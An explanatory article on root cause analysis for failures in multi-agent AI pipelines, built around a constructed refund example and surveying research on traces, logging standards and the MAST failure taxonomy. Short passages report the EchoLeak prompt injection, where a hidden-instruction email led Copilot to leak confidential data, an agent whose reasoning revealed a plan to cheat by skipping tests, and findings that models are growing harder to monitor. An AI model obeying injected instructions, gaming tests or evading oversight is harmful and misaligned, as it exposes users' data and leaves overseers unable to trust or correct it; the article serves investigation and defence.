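# Root cause analysis of failures in pipelines of AI agents

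## Agent pipelines, failures and root causes

Root cause analysis traces a bad outcome back to the conditions that produced it, so that people can change them before the outcome recurs. An agent pipeline, also called a multi-agent system, is a group of AI agents that pass work to one another to complete one task. A pipeline can finish without logging an error and still deliver a wrong result, and the mistake that caused it may have occurred several agents before the point where someone notices the problem.

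An agent is a language model with instructions and tools that takes actions to complete a task. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text. The surrounding software carries out actions such as querying a database, running code or sending a payment, then gives the model the result as text and prompts it for the next action. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent observes, reasons, acts through a tool and updates its memory before the next round. Developers split a task among several agents when its instructions, background material and goals start to interfere with one another in a single agent.

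An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task, instructs the other agents, collects what they return and assembles the result. In *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), Anthropic recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses, and it has built its coding tool Claude Code this way. Each of Claude Code's subordinate agents works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns a summary of its findings. This keeps the orchestrator's window free for the main task, but the orchestrator often acts on a summary without seeing the original. Anthropic warns that a few such handoffs often lose critical details.

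A step is one turn by one agent, including its input and output. A trace is the ordered record of all steps in one run. A transcript is the readable part of a trace and often contains only the agents' outputs.

### A constructed example: the refund pipeline

The following case is constructed. No real shop ran this pipeline, and the figures are round on purpose.

An online shop refunds the full price of goods returned within 30 days and half the price after that. A customer returns a 200-euro order on day 40, so the shop owes 100 euros. Four agents and a payment tool handle the return.

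| Part | Its job | What it does with the day-40 order |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Divides the task and instructs the others | Requests the rule, the amount, the check and the payment |
| Policy agent | Summarises the refund policy | Leaves the 30-day limit out of its summary |
| Calculator agent | Works out the amount | Returns 200 euros |
| Checker agent | Checks the arithmetic, and only that | Passes the 200 euros |
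| Payment tool | Pays, and asks for human approval only above 250 euros | Pays 200 euros without asking anyone |

Over one weekend the pipeline handles 120 such orders without a crash. It overpays 36 of them (30 percent) by 100 euros each, which costs the shop 3,600 euros. The other 84 customers get the right amount.

### Failures that do not crash

A failure is a run that ends in a wrong or harmful result, whether or not a software error occurred. An incident is an event in real use that caused harm or nearly did. The refund weekend was one incident with 36 failures, none of which would have been detected by monitoring for crashes.

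Traditional programs are easier to start debugging because they usually throw an exception, an error signal that interrupts the normal flow, and the programmer can trace the problem backwards from there. An agent can fail without raising an error. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, add that in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50.

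For *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve example multi-agent systems at least twenty times each and classified the failures. About 75 percent were silent: the output looked plausible but was incomplete (47.6 percent of all failures) or contained a wrong fact or name (27.7 percent). Exceptions made up 6.4 percent and timeouts 1.9 percent, and most of the remainder were empty answers. The systems used small models from 2025 or earlier, and a language model classified the failures. When Ma and colleagues gave the same outputs to other models, these disagreed considerably about the type of failure. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the difference between 75 and 6 percent is large enough to support the conclusion that silent failures were more common than exceptions.

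A tool can also start a silent failure by returning a well-formed reply with a success code and a wrong number in it. In the tests of *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), an unprotected agent that received such replies gave wrong answers 74.0 percent of the time. With a second model added as a judge, about 70 percent of answers were still wrong, even when the judge could block them. The judge did better when it saw the results of consistency checks, such as whether the records that meet a condition and those that fail it add up to the total. It then flagged 82.4 percent of the faulty runs, but also 13.9 percent of the sound ones. The refund checker has the same weakness as the judge without evidence, since nothing in its instructions tells it to go back to the policy.

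Adding more software tests may not be enough to catch silent failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed a personal-assistant system that had been in continuous use since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. People reading the output caught roughly 70 percent of the system's silent failures, while the automated checks kept passing during most incidents. Wu considers the most dangerous failures to be those in which the model received an error and turned it into fluent, believable text for the user. These findings come from a single system.

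### Proximate causes, contributing factors and root causes

Incident investigation developed in several industries. In factories, engineers traced defective products back through the production process. Toyota's practice of asking "why" several times in a row and Kaoru Ishikawa's fishbone diagram, which groups possible causes by kind, both come from Japanese manufacturing. In aviation, the US Congress first granted authority to investigate accidents in 1926, according to AINonline's *NTSB Marks 50th Anniversary* (2017). In 1928 a federal committee published a common method of analysis, which Holloway and Johnson compare with modern practice in *A Look at Aircraft Accident Analysis in the Early Days*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated aircraft accidents since 1967. Software operations teams now study outages in a similar way, writing blameless postmortems, which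 are accounts of incidents meant to identify missing safeguards rather than a culprit.

The 1928 method had investigators assign a percentage to each cause of a crash. In its worked example, a seaplane's engine stops at 200 feet, and the pilot hesitates between two landing places, stalls and crashes. The committee attributed 75 percent of the crash to the pilot and 25 percent to the engine, where a cracked gear had failed. Agencies today distinguish kinds of cause instead of assigning percentages because, as Holloway and Johnson explain, there may be no objective way to weigh a human error against a managerial or technical one.

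The proximate cause is the immediate event that produced the harm. A contributing factor is a condition that made the failure possible or more likely but was not enough to cause it alone. A root cause is a contributing factor whose removal would prevent the failure and others like it. A failure may have several root causes.

An NTSB finding on a June 2008 accident during the pushback of a regional jet lists both a proximate cause and a contributing factor. The board said the probable cause was the lack of communication between the tug driver and the wing walker, who watches the wing's clearance, together with the driver's failure to monitor the wing walker. It named lightning near the airport as a contributing factor, since the ground crew were not wearing headsets because of it. A search for a root cause would focus on how a crew communicates without headsets, because an airport can change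 that but cannot prevent lightning.

Investigators of software failures may be tempted to stop early because there is nearly always a recent change to blame. Microsoft's training text *Design root cause analysis for agent failures* describes an invented retailer whose completed checkouts drop by 15 percent. Customers give up at the payment step, although the payment agent is working correctly. The proximate cause is that the payment service rejects prices written as "$99.99" instead of "99.99". Upstream, the pricing agent has moved to a new model that sometimes adds the dollar sign. Microsoft calls the model change the root cause and the missing format check a contributing factor. However, going back to the old model ends only this failure, and the next model change may cause a similar one, whereas a format check would catch them all. By the definition above, the missing check is the better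 candidate for the root cause, and Microsoft's own list of preventive measures starts with a format check.

In the refund pipeline, the proximate cause is the calculator's figure of 200 euros, which the payment tool paid out. The incomplete summary, the checker's narrow instruction and the 250-euro threshold are possible contributing factors. We can't determine from these facts alone which of them is a root cause.

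### What strains the older methods

Agent pipelines have three features that root cause analysis methods from factories and aviation did not have to handle: the same input can give different outputs, agents communicate in ambiguous natural language, and errors pass from one agent to another.

Variation comes first from the model, which normally picks each next word partly at random. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. Over these 1,140 runs, the agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 is identical) but filled in the details less consistently (0.69). Their final texts matched word for word in fewer than 5 percent of comparisons. Differences in the choice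 and order of tools predicted whether a task succeeded, but differences in detail did not.

Those models were from 2024 and 2025 and ran at their default randomness, but the problem persists in newer models with less randomness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times on 15 models, the latest from mid-2026, and set the randomness to zero wherever the model allowed it. They score a task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for every model. The refund pipeline, which is right in 70 percent of cases, would score 0.16.

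This makes the most natural test, running the case again, unreliable. An unchanged pipeline with a 30 percent failure rate will pass three re-runs in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so a repair that does nothing would appear to work just as often.

Natural language can introduce errors that format checks miss. Conventional programs exchange data in fixed formats, and a simple check would have caught the dollar sign in Microsoft's example. But "Customers receive a full refund" is true of only some orders, and no format check would detect the missing condition. Vagueness also increases the variation. In Yagubyan's runs, deliberately underspecified requests lowered the agreement in details from 0.72 to 0.52, a larger effect than the choice of model had. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models were still sensitive to rewording that preserved an instruction's meaning, although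 most coped well with plain technical faults such as a failed tool call. An investigator therefore has to establish both what one agent wrote and how the next agent interpreted it.

Errors can also spread from one agent to another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a workflow and counted how many agents adopted it. In five of the six software frameworks tested, every agent adopted it, even in some set-ups with an explicit reviewer. This is a harsh test, since an agent has more reason to trust its own instructions than a message from another agent. Agents can instead weaken or correct an error, and Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that a score for the final answer does not show which of these happened.

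Agents often correct errors. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which agents see and revise one another's answers. Of 500 debates that ended correctly, 91.2 percent contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally frequent in successful and failed debates, at 35 percent. A wrong framing of the question that persisted through the discussion appeared in 8 percent of the successes and 60 percent of the failures. Part of this gap may come from how the label is defined, because a debate that never corrects a wrong framing will seldom end well. The 91.2 percent figure matters more in practice, because it means that finding an error in a failed transcript is not enough to show that the error caused the failure.

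Sometimes a pipeline fails without any agent making a false statement. In some of Ma and colleagues' runs, one agent retrieved the right answer, but the agent responsible for revising the plan kept rejecting that answer until time ran out.

### What an investigator must answer

Investigators should first establish what happened. NASA's rules for investigating mishaps (2000) had investigators work backward from the last event to construct a timeline, and then determine "dominant and contributing root causes", in the plural. For the refunds, the timeline should cover the 84 correct payments as well as the 36 wrong ones. If all 120 summaries omitted the 30-day limit, the omission alone could not explain why only some of the payments were wrong.

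With a shared label for the type of failure, such as lost information or weak checking, the shop can compare its weekend failure with other people's cases. Researchers have drawn up catalogues of failure types for this purpose, one of which lists 14 failure modes.

An investigator may be able to name the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. That still does not explain why the failure was possible. The investigator would also need to know why the checker's instruction was so narrow and why a payment of twice the correct amount needed no approval.

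A suspected root cause needs to be tested. In Microsoft's example of a fictional retailer, a new model went live at 3:15 a.m. and failures began at 3:17, which suggests that the new model caused them. To test this, an engineer sends the same failing request to the old and new models and compares the results. In the refund example, the shop would restore the 30-day limit to the summary, change nothing else, and re-run the order enough times to detect a 30 percent failure rate.

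## What must be recorded to explain a failure

To re-run the refund order with the 30-day limit restored, the shop needs a record of what the policy agent read, what it wrote, and what the calculator agent received. A transcript of outputs will not include all of this.

### The fields of a trace

The most basic fields are identifiers for the run, the step and the agent. They let an investigator put the steps in order and tell 120 refund orders apart.

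The trace also needs the full input to each step, meaning all the text the model received: the agent's standing instructions (its system prompt), the task, messages from other agents, tool results and anything the surrounding software added. The software may shorten or summarise earlier messages before passing them on, so an investigator can't reliably reconstruct an input from the outputs that came before it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, express this formally. They record a step as

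*o*ₜ = (*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ, *a*(*t*), step ID, agent ID)

where *x*ₜ is the input at step *t*, *y*ₜ is the output and *a*(*t*) is the agent that acts. The input is *x*ₜ = φ(*h*ₜ₋₁), where *h*ₜ₋₁ is the history of the run up to that point and φ is the software's rule for what the next agent gets to see. A transcript of outputs leaves out the result of φ. A reader can see that one message came before another, but not whether the later agent ever received the earlier message.

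For every tool call, the trace should contain the tool's name, arguments, status and raw result, because a call can return a success code with a wrong number.

Other fields describe the pipeline as a whole, including its agents, their instructions and tools, and the code that connects them. These fields should also include the exact model version and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. In Microsoft's hypothetical checkout failure, the engineers could suspect the new pricing model only because they knew when it had gone live.

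An investigator also needs to know which outputs went into which inputs. A text search will find a message that the software copied word for word, but a summary is harder to match, so it is safer for the software to log the source of each message when it assembles the input.

Replay means restoring a run at a chosen step and continuing from there. It requires the state of everything outside the model, such as files, database records and the date. Suppose the shop re-runs a return requested on day 28 a week later, and the pipeline reads the current date. The return will count as late, so the shop will be testing a different case.

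| Field | What it would show in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Run, step and agent identifiers | Which steps belong to the 36 overpaid orders and which to the other 84 |
| Full input | Whether the policy text with the 30-day limit reached the policy agent |
| Output | That the agent's summary lacks the limit |
| Tool calls and results | That the payment tool paid 200 euros without asking for approval |
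| Standing instructions | That the checker's job was to check the arithmetic and nothing else |
| Model version and settings | Whether the shop or its supplier changed a model before the weekend |
| Links from outputs to inputs | That the calculator worked from the incomplete summary |
| State for replay | The return date and the policy as they stood that weekend |

The investigator can find where the 30-day limit was lost by comparing the policy agent's input with its output. Here the limit is in the input but missing from the summary, so the policy agent dropped it. If the limit were missing from the input as well, the fault would lie earlier, in the policy document or in the tool that fetched it. The investigator could not distinguish these two cases from a transcript of outputs alone, because in both the policy agent writes that customers receive a full refund, the calculator returns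 200 euros and the checker approves.

The shop needs the same fields for the 84 orders it refunded correctly. If the summaries for those orders also lacked the limit, something else in the calculator's input must have led it to the right amount, and only a trace of a successful run would show what. If a pipeline saves full traces only after a complaint, there will be no traces of successful runs to compare with the failures.

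### How much the missing inputs matter

Chen and colleagues measured the value of these fields with TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs drawn from 380 runs of three systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, had 85 of the failures, and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, had 91. Both worked on questions that take several steps and often a web search. The remaining 44 failures came from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. The benchmark treats SWE-Agent's planning and tool-use parts as separate components.

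A small program collected the traces by relaying every request to the language model and copying both the request and the reply. This required no changes to the agents' code, so a team could add such a program to a pipeline already in use. The program also logged tool calls, with their arguments and results, where it could observe them. It did not record what happened inside a tool, so the shop would still have to log separately how its payment tool applied the 250-euro rule.

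Each trace is a JSON file. Its metadata contain the task, the system's name, the agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. Each step record contains the fields in the formula above, plus raw tool logs if the step used a tool. Each trace comes with a runnable copy of the system.

Three people with experience in debugging such systems read the complete traces and labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Under their labelling rule, they could hold a checker responsible for an error it should have caught. Before any discussion, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They settled uncertain cases together.

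GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then tried to name the same agent and step. It could look up individual steps, and the researchers removed different parts of the trace to see how the results changed. Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which GPT-4o named the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it named the labelled step.

| What the model could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
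|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Trace without metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Trace without inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Outputs only | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The model identified the step that caused the failure in about 66 of the 220 runs when it had full traces, and in about 37 when it had only outputs. This is a relative gain of 76 percent, but even with full traces the model got the step wrong in seven out of ten runs. Its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent depended less on the fields missing from the outputs-only version. This may be partly because a run has far fewer agents than steps, so a guess is more likely to be right.

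In these experiments the model also received the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the results of the software tests. Without that information, its step accuracy on full traces fell from 0.30 to 0.26. The record should therefore also include the correct result, which for the refund orders is the 100 euros the shop owed.

The annotators had read the full traces, so the experiment measures how much of their judgement a model can reproduce from less material. Newer models might score higher in every row of the table, but they would still have to guess at any instruction or message missing from the trace.

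Who&When, an earlier benchmark of 184 failed runs, contains only the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21 percent of its cases, or about 39 runs, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs. This estimate supports the case for their own rival benchmark. When they re-ran the original system for one case to recover the missing inputs, most of the ambiguity disappeared. The same model's step accuracy on Who&When was only 12.5 to 13.5 percent, which also suggests that failures are hard to attribute from outputs alone.

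Who&When includes some of the agents' written reasoning. According to Chen and colleagues, it lacks the context of each decision: the agent's own prompt, the exact history it received and the tool information that the software added.

### Evidence from outside the run

Some causes lie outside any single run, such as a model update or a change to a tool. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent into use) should keep for investigators, and matches each item to the kinds of cause it could reveal. It groups the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information.

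Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of every component. They include prompts, written reasoning, actions and outside text such as web pages. They also cover the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code around the model. A filter in the scaffolding may have let a malicious instruction through, or a parser may have turned a correct answer into a wrong tool call. Without a log of the scaffolding, either fault could look like the model's.

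System documentation includes the exact versions of the model and the system, settings such as temperature and random seeds, and change logs for training data, training methods and scaffolding code. Ezell and colleagues also include access to the system, because an investigator may have to reconstruct the incident with the same model version in the same environment. For severe incidents, they suggest that developers let investigators work on site or through a special interface.

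Tool information covers what each tool can do, its version and instructions, how the agent gained access and which errors occurred. It also covers the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. An agent's own logs can miss some of this. For example, logs made up of browser snapshots may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

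Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025, to show what public information about a failure can leave out. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack but don't establish whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's reasoning and the change log of Microsoft's defences.

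The list draws on practice in aviation and other safety-critical fields. Ezell and colleagues did not test whether investigators with all of this evidence reach better conclusions. TraceElephant's results support keeping inputs, prompts and system descriptions, but do not cover change logs or tool state.

### Spans, parent links and OpenTelemetry

Software teams already have a standard way to record a task that passes through many programs, known as distributed tracing. Each operation produces a span, a record with a name, a start time, an end time, a status and other details. Every span carries the identifier of its trace and of its parent, the span that started it. From these parent links, a tracing tool can draw the refund run as a tree:

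```
Refund workflow
└─ Orchestrator
   ├─ Policy agent ── model call
   ├─ Calculator agent ── model call
   ├─ Checker agent ── model call
   └─ Payment tool
```

The tree shows which agent called which, and when. It does not show that the policy agent's summary became part of the calculator's input, because both agents are children of the orchestrator and the tree has no link between them. A developer can add a link between the two spans, or record the full inputs and look for the summary in the calculator's input.

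Errors are easier to trace than missing information. In its documentation, the monitoring company Honeycomb advises developers to copy a failed tool call's error status to its parent span, so that the failure is visible higher up the tree. The refund run has no error status to copy because every span ends normally.

The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes common names for spans and their fields, so that tools from different vendors can read the same trace. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the span for a single model call.

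These conventions still have "Development" status, so names and fields can change. In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository, which had no official release as of 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Before the move, every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part on generative AI, as a list by the database company Greptime (2026) shows. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, version 1.38 added details of tool definitions and calls, and version 1.41 added the workflow span.

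OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software uses version 1.36 or earlier of its semantic conventions not to change the version it emits by default. Two agents in one pipeline may therefore use different names for the same field, and an investigator who searches for only one name will miss the records that use the other.

A trace that follows the conventions may still lack the text that the refund investigation needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version, made capturing prompts and replies optional and required a way to turn it off, partly for privacy. *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes definitions of the tools available to an agent opt-in. A team should therefore check that its tracing captures the text of inputs as well as timings and model names.

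A team can also log its agents without adopting these conventions. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) monitored seven applications on two agent platforms by logging six types of event: the start and end of the application, the start and end of each agent's work, each model call and each tool use.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

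Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to keep the logs they control. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, they must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26(6), also with a six-month minimum, according to a guide by the appliedAI Institute.

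None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

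A system already on the market before the relevant date also has a grace period, which ends if its design changes significantly. A shop's refund pipeline would probably not count as high-risk, so these articles would not govern what the shop records.

Logs that comply with Article 12 may not be enough to explain a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are insufficient where people and AI share the work. Many serious failures there come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. In the refund case, such a log would show that no one approved the payments, but not who chose the 250-euro threshold or whether anyone was supposed to review smaller payments afterwards.

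### Privacy and storage cost

Full inputs contain whatever customers typed, and tool results can include addresses and account details. Chen and colleagues avoided recording much of this sensitive data by using public benchmark tasks and a browser without a personal profile. They then filtered out possible personal identifiers automatically and inspected every trace by hand. A company that serves real customers has to either store sensitive data or remove it.

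Chen and colleagues mention the option of replacing sensitive text with a hash, a short code computed from the text. Matching hashes could show that the policy agent's summary reached the calculator unchanged, but not that the summary lacked the 30-day limit. For this investigation, the shop would do better to remove names and addresses and leave the policy text readable.

Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs and that developers keep the complete logs for investigators. Developers would keep the complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins. For agents that handle money or work in other risky settings, the longer period would apply from the start. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic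 and OpenAI had agreements that the provider would store nothing by default. A company that relies on its model provider's logs may therefore have no logs to examine when a complaint arrives.

Storage needs can grow faster than the length of a run, because each input may repeat everything before it. The Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant average about 29 model calls. In a run of that length, if every call produced a text of equal length and every input contained all earlier texts, the inputs would take up 14 times as much space as the outputs. Software can avoid most of this repetition by storing each message once and listing, in order, the messages that each input contained. That list also records which output fed which input. Text that the software shortened or rewrote on the way needs its own entry.

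### Agents that run at the same time

The TraceElephant format assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, so one sequence of numbers describes the whole run. But an orchestrator can start several agents at once. Suppose the shop's orchestrator started the policy agent and the calculator together, and the calculator read the refund rule from a file that the policy agent was updating. The calculator might read the old rule for one order and the new summary for the next, depending on which agent was faster.

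When steps overlap, a log sorted by finishing time could mislead the investigator. It would list the summary before the calculation even if the calculator had read the file before the summary was written to it. Spans show the overlap because they record both start and end times, although clocks on different machines may disagree by more than the gap between two steps. The investigator can establish what the calculator read only if the trace records the file's content or version at the moment of reading.

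### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this can be valuable evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation at OpenAI in which an agent's reasoning showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. They also warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that led to the answer.

Recent evidence suggests that investigators will be able to rely less on a model's written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), drew on 25 expert interviews and examined written reasoning as one of five sources of information about a model. It concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that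 several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. Some were weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). One finding, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down any working.

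In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. They call these imperfect measures of monitorability, but conclude that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

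If the policy agent's reasoning never mentions the 30-day limit, the agent may have missed it in the policy or left it out for a reason it did not write down. The agent's input and output are enough to show that the limit disappeared at this step. To find out why, the shop can change the agent's instructions or the wording of the policy and rerun the step many times.

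## Kinds of failure found in multi-agent systems

To compare its overpayments with failures in other people's systems, the shop needs common names for failure modes, the recurring ways a system fails. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the starting point for much of the later work.

### How researchers built MAST

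Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers develop categories from their material instead of starting with a hypothesis. Expert annotators read about 150 traces, wrote short descriptions of what went wrong and compared each new description with the earlier ones. They merged, split and reworded the categories until further traces revealed no new kinds of failure.

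Annotators then labelled small batches of traces independently and revised the definitions wherever they disagreed. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching judgements and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but these annotators had discussed the definitions at length. Someone who has only read the definitions may apply them less consistently.

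Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions to a language model, OpenAI's o1, to label more traces than people could read. Its judgements matched the experts' 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that about 74 percent agreement would be expected by chance. Chance agreement is high because most failure modes are absent from most runs, so two annotators who usually answer "absent" will usually agree.

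The model labelled 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Two of the frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general questions. All the agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the frequencies may differ for current models.

The taxonomy changed between versions of the paper. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, an early workshop version, had 18 failure modes in four categories. Later versions have 14 modes in three categories, and the categories' shares also changed between revisions. The latest version, from October 2025, gives shares of 44.2, 32.3 and 23.5 percent, but *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* still quoted 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 percent in June 2026.

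### The 14 failure modes

The percentages in this table come from the October 2025 version. They add up to 100, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all labels assigned and do not show how many runs contained each mode. The examples are invented and use the refund shop.

| Failure mode | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | **44.2%** | |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | 11.8% | The orchestrator asks for an amount in euros, and the calculator returns a percentage |
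| 1.2 Disobey role specification | 1.5% | The checker orders the payment itself, which is the orchestrator's job |
| 1.3 Step repetition | 15.7% | The policy agent summarises the same policy five times for one order |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | The orchestrator loses its latest messages and continues from an earlier point |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | The refund is complete, but the agents keep discussing it |
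| **Inter-agent misalignment** | **32.3%** | |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | 2.2% | Halfway through an order, the agents start again from the beginning |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% | An order shows two return dates, and the calculator picks one without asking |
| 2.3 Task derailment | 7.4% | The calculator starts writing advice on how to reduce returns |
| 2.4 Information withholding | 0.85% | The policy agent reads the 30-day limit and leaves it out of its summary |
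| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% | The summary includes the limit, and the calculator takes no notice of it |
| 2.6 Reasoning–action mismatch | 13.2% | The calculator reasons that half the price is due, then submits 200 euros |
| **Task verification** | **23.5%** | |
| 3.1 Premature termination | 6.2% | The orchestrator closes the order before the payment has gone out |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | The checker tests the arithmetic but not the rule behind it |
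| 3.3 Incorrect verification | 9.1% | The checker compares 200 euros with the full policy and wrongly approves it |

Four modes account for more than half of all labels: step repetition, reasoning–action mismatch, unawareness of termination conditions, and disobeying the task specification. Information withholding is the rarest mode, and its share is so small that a few mistakes by the model annotator could change it considerably.

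Several failure modes can occur in one exchange. In a run described by Cemri and colleagues, an agent operating a phone app did not tell its supervisor agent what form the username had to take. The supervisor did not ask, and kept trying to log in until the task failed. The run combined two modes, withholding information and failing to ask for clarification, and either agent could have prevented the failure.

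### Two labels for the refund failure

The refund case also fits two labels. The policy agent had the 30-day limit in its input but left it out of its summary, which is information withholding (2.4). The checker approved the amount without comparing it with the policy, which is incomplete verification (3.2). In MAST, "withholding" covers any failure to pass on information that another agent needs, whether intentional or not.

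The checker was instructed to check only the arithmetic, so it did not disobey its role specification (1.2). MAST labels describe behaviour, so an agent can follow its instructions exactly and still be labelled for incomplete verification.

MAST allows several labels per run, so the shop can record both. Pitre and colleagues also allow several labels in their taxonomy of communication failures because several causes may interact in one failure. Analysts may disagree when they have to choose a single main label, for example to chart the most common failures. One might choose the omission because it came first, and another the weak check because it was the last chance to stop the payment.

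People disagree about a failure's primary category. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds practised on example cases, then sorted failed runs into four categories derived from MAST. Their agreement on the primary category was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that can be used for more than two annotators. A fourth person reviewed the evidence and made the final decision, with authority to overrule the other three.

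*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult a stronger model, and used a model to label each failed run with one primary MAST mode and any others present. A human annotator agreed with the primary label in 35 of 40 runs. They agreed on all ten runs in two of the four set-ups, and on eight and seven in the other two. With ten runs per set-up, these differences may be due to chance.

Three experts labelled 50 runs of AI research agents for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026). Failures that left concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicted the final report, were easier to judge than failures that required an opinion about the agent's thinking. The study therefore treats its results on depth of thought and adaptability as less certain.

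A failure may also not fit any label well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failures of forecasting agents to MAST. In one, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence, which is a verification failure. In another, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view, which is a communication breakdown. In the third, agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates, which no single MAST mode described cleanly.

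### Trials of design changes

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from the system's design and that a better model alone would not fix them. To test this, they changed ChatDev's design while keeping the model the same. One change rewrote the agents' role instructions to respect the company's hierarchy. The other changed the workflow to send work back for revision until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the revisions had resolved the reviewers' objections.

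They measured the results on 32 programming tasks:

| Version of ChatDev | Success rate | Tasks solved | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 8 of 32 | |
| Rewritten role instructions | 34.4% | 11 of 32 | 9.4 |
| New workflow | 40.6% | 13 of 32 | 15.6 |

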